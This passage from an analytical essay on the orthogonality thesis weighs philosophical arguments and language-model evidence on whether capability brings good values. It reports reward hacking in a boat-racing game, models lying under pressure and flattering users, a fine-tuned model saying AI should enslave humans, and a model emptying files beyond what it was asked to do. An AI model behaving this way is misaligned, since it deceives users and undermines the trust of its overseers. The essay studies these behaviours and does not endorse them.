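Häggström's reply explains how an agent could keep a bizarre goal however deeply it reflected. But it assumes that the agent starts with a single clear goal that settles every comparison. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow goal, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never really have had that goal. He admits that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

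He also passes on a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, another researcher in the field, that the truth may lie between the orthogonality thesis and the view that every sufficiently intelligent agent finds and follows the one true morality. If an agent's goals drift as it reflects and eventually settle, the first view implies that they could settle almost anywhere, and the second that they can settle in only one place. But there might be a dozen possible places. We could then infer something about an agent's goals from its intelligence, but not that they were good.

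The philosopher Peter Railton gives a different argument for a link between intelligence and morality. In a passage that Dung quotes, he suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may have a common root. A girl who learns to tell when her brother is upset is also learning to read faces and predict what people will do. If these abilities develop together, engineers might not be able to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton claims only that moral sensitivity might come by default, not that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

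He supports this partly with evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, which looks weak given the near-zero correlation between psychopathy and overall ability. His idea is also more convincing about noticing suffering than about wanting to relieve it, since a con man has to be very good at reading people and uses that skill to choose his victims.

### From true moral beliefs to good goals

Another argument for premise 6 starts from moral realism. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that if there are facts about right and wrong, intelligent agents will tend to have true beliefs about them, because they tend to have true beliefs in general. It adds that believing something is wrong is a strong reason and motive not to do it, and concludes that a superintelligence will probably have moral goals.

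Each step describes a tendency, and the combined tendency can be much weaker than any single step. If intelligence affects goals only through moral beliefs, and the relationships are linear, we can multiply the correlations. Two correlations of 0.5 would give a correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and goals. The human figures are lower, at about 0.2 between ability and less prejudice and about 0.2 between moral reasoning and conduct. Their product is 0.04, which is close to zero. These are crude proxies for knowing and following the moral truth, and a moral realist can reply that a superintelligence would know far more of that truth than any human does, but the knowledge would still have to motivate it.

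If the strong form of moral internalism is true, any agent that sincerely makes a moral judgement has some motivation to act on it. Häggström's "Moral Realism Tall Order" combines three claims: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He is sceptical of this combination but doesn't rule it out.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers cited by Dung, 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists hold a weaker version of the view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational,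 and that other desires can override them. A machine might not meet those conditions, or it might have a stronger desire for something else, such as making paperclips.

To give his opponents their best case, Dung assumes that strong internalism is true. He argues that it limits what counts as a moral judgement, but not what an agent will do. Suppose we call a promise sincere only if the person intends to keep it. Sincere promises are then more reliable than promises in general, but someone can still promise to return your car and then sell it. In the same way, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. Strong internalism would imply only that the machine hadn't made a genuine moral judgement.

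This fits Dung's reply to Müller, Cannon and Railton that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it. A superintelligence might write better papers on ethics than any philosopher and be able to reconsider all its goals, but if it doesn't care about morality, it has no motive to change them.

Even if the whole Tall Order holds, we might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then convert all available matter, including us, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

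### Where Dung's replies are weakest

Dung's main argument assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal, and that nothing can motivate it unless it serves that goal. Müller and Cannon dispute something close to this. People do seem to change what they want for its own sake. A man who has lived for money may stop caring about it after he has a daughter, even though he never thought that being a father would make him richer.

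One of Dung's two replies is that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. But if those are our only final goals, they exclude nearly everything we mean by good or bad values, including Clarkson's devotion to ending the slave trade. Values could then change a great deal while final goals stayed the same, so a fixed final goal would be less of an obstacle to moral improvement than Dung's argument requires. He would do better to say, as Byrnes does, that human drives include social ones.

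His other reply is that human and artificial minds may differ. Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which they specify a reward and the system learns to get more of it. The method works with almost any reward, so a system's skill looks independent of its goal. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race would have.

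This is good evidence about narrow skills, but Dung leaves open whether only some rewards can produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs, and whether the argument applies to systems trained in other ways.

Another problem is that a reward shapes a system's goals without necessarily becoming one of them. Evolution favoured people who had more descendants, yet many of us use contraception. If the reward doesn't determine a machine's final goal, Dung can't use it to show that the goal is fixed. The machine's goals might then be better or worse than its reward, or something nobody anticipated.

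Dung's treatment of internalism also has a weakness. Some internalists say that people who are unmoved by morality don't fully grasp moral words. If so, an unmoved machine would lack some understanding that ordinary people have, even though a superintelligence is supposed to exceed us in nearly every domain. Dung says that what such an agent lacks has nothing to do with intelligence. That is right if understanding cruelty only means knowing which acts are cruel and why people object to them, but it is less obvious if, as Sliwa's view suggests, part of moral understanding comes from experience, such as having been bullied.

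But this could prove at most that the machine wouldn't deserve the name "superintelligence". As Dung notes, an AI might be able to overpower humanity by being better than us in a few strategically important areas.

### Evidence from language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, allow a partial test. If intelligence led to good values, more capable models should both know more about morality and behave better.

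Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of capability. More capable models did much better on ETHICS, a test of whether a model recognises ordinary moral judgements. But they did worse on MACHIAVELLI, which uses text adventure games in which players can gain by harming others, and they were more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated whatever answer the user seemed to prefer. These models are now long out of date.

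Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated honesty from knowledge more carefully. They put a model under pressure to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement, and then asked neutral questions to find out what it believed, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie only if it contradicted the model's neutral answers. Models trained with more computing power got more facts right but also tended to lie more often. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. The researchers think that honesty in models comes more from developers' design choices and later training than from capability.

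*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. Takemoto tested 75 model versions on dilemmas in which a driverless car has to hit one group or another. Larger models made choices closer to those of the millions of people who had answered similar questions online. The distance from human preferences was roughly proportional to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). Making a model ten times larger therefore reduced the distance by about 21%, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger.

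A model can agree with the public and still be wrong, since the dilemmas also included choices about whether to favour people for being fit or having high social status. We also can't learn much about how a model treats its users from its choices about whom a car should hit.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether nine models would change a moral answer after reading that experts or most people disagreed with it. More capable models were better at resisting misleading pressure on factual questions, but capability made no difference on moral questions.

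The table collects these results. A positive number means that more capable, more heavily trained or larger models did better, and 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly.

| What the researchers measured | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Recognising ordinary moral judgements | 0.82 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
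| Knowing the facts in the honesty test | 0.87 |
| Not lying under pressure | −0.60 |
| Agreeing with the public about driverless cars | 0.73 |
| Resisting misleading pressure on moral questions | −0.03 |

Moral knowledge clearly rises with capability, but good behaviour doesn't reliably rise with it. The last row deserves little weight, because the models in that experiment, most of them fairly old, initially got only about half of the two-choice moral questions right, which is about what guessing would achieve. Kim and Flanigan also found that models followed helpful and misleading pressure on moral questions about equally often. But we should expect equal rates if a model's first answers are unrelated to the official ones, because both kinds of pressure then just push it away from whatever it said first.

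Companies' own reports are more recent and give mixed evidence. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the results of safety tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned (behaved more as its developers intend) than its predecessor on most measures, but less aligned than the company's more capable recent models. This suggests that capability and good behaviour rise together. But in its report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also from June, the company judged Mythos 5 to be slightly less aligned than the older Mythos Preview, though more aligned than most earlier models.

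By September the results were less encouraging. Anthropic found that overall misaligned behaviour was slightly worse in Mythos 5.1 than in one of its Opus models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model was more capable than Opus 5 but gave harmless responses slightly less often. When it worked as an agent without the released product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so the change may be partly due to a general tendency to refuse less.

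A well-behaved model can still be more dangerous than a less capable one that behaves worse. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and, because of its capabilities, probably its greatest alignment-related risk so far. In one test, a user asked an early version to rewrite some code, which meant deleting files, but forgot to provide a tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, and researchers detected internal activity as it did so that they associate with guilt over wrongdoing. Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish the task and had no hidden aim. Whatever that activity amounts to, it didn't stop the model from emptying the files, which is an example of the gap between understanding and motivation that Dung describes.

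### What the comparison leaves out

None of these results isolates the effect of intelligence. Language models learn from human writing, most of it by people who care about others at least a little. A larger model absorbs more of what those people thought, including their moral views. If it agrees with us about driverless cars, we have learned something about a mind formed by human culture, and we can't generalize from that to all minds.

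Developers also train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the companies with the most capable models may put more work into this. Takemoto chose models that already had this training, because models without it often fail to give usable answers. He found no sign that newer models did better than older ones of the same size, but nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which is too short a period to rule out an effect of better training.

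One experiment changed a model's values while leaving most of its abilities intact. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, a capable model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about morality. When the model was then asked a set of unrelated questions, it gave immoral answers about a fifth of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. So a capable model's values can change quickly for the worse. But the bad behaviour spread far beyond code, which suggests that the model had learned something like a general idea of wrongdoing. Railton could take some encouragement from that, though here the general idea helped to make the model worse.

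A cleaner test would need an agent that had learned neither from human writing nor from training in values. AlphaZero comes close, because it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It became far better than any human at both games and shows no sign of caring about anyone. But Müller and Cannon expect moral reflection only from an intelligence general enough to think about something other than the game. AlphaZero is too narrow to refute them, and nobody has built a general intelligence without using human writing or training in values.

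### What people expect of clever machines

Premise 6 appeals to people even without this evidence. Myers and Everett ran nine studies, with 3,895 participants in total, on how people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. In some, participants read that experts had rated the intelligence of an AI called OmegaAI, or of a man called Tom, as very high or very low. In others, a breakthrough suddenly raised the AI's or the man's intelligence from a low level. Participants then said how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the AI or the man to be.

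Participants expected greater intelligence to bring better morals in both cases. Myers and Everett then separated moral competence, such as predicting whether an act will have bad results, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid harming them. They told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve whatever goals an agent has. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis define it almost exactly this way, but participants still expected a smarter agent to have better moral motivation as well as greater moral competence. In one study, a jump in intelligence raised expectations of moral motivation about twice as much for the AI as for Tom. If anything, we have more reason to expect the link in Tom, who shares our instincts and has to live among other people.

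A smarter AI also seemed more trustworthy. It seemed more dangerous in some studies, less dangerous in others, and neither in the rest.

The participants were mainly British. They judged short descriptions of imaginary agents and might react differently to a machine they had used. Some may also have assumed that the AI's builders wanted it to behave well. Myers and Everett doubt that this explains the results, because the breakthrough they described improved only the AI's intelligence.

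People who rely on this inference may not be far wrong about today's chatbots, because developers have worked hard to make capable models behave well. But Myers and Everett worry that if voters and politicians think smarter machines become safer on their own, they may see less need for that work, which could make the belief less accurate.
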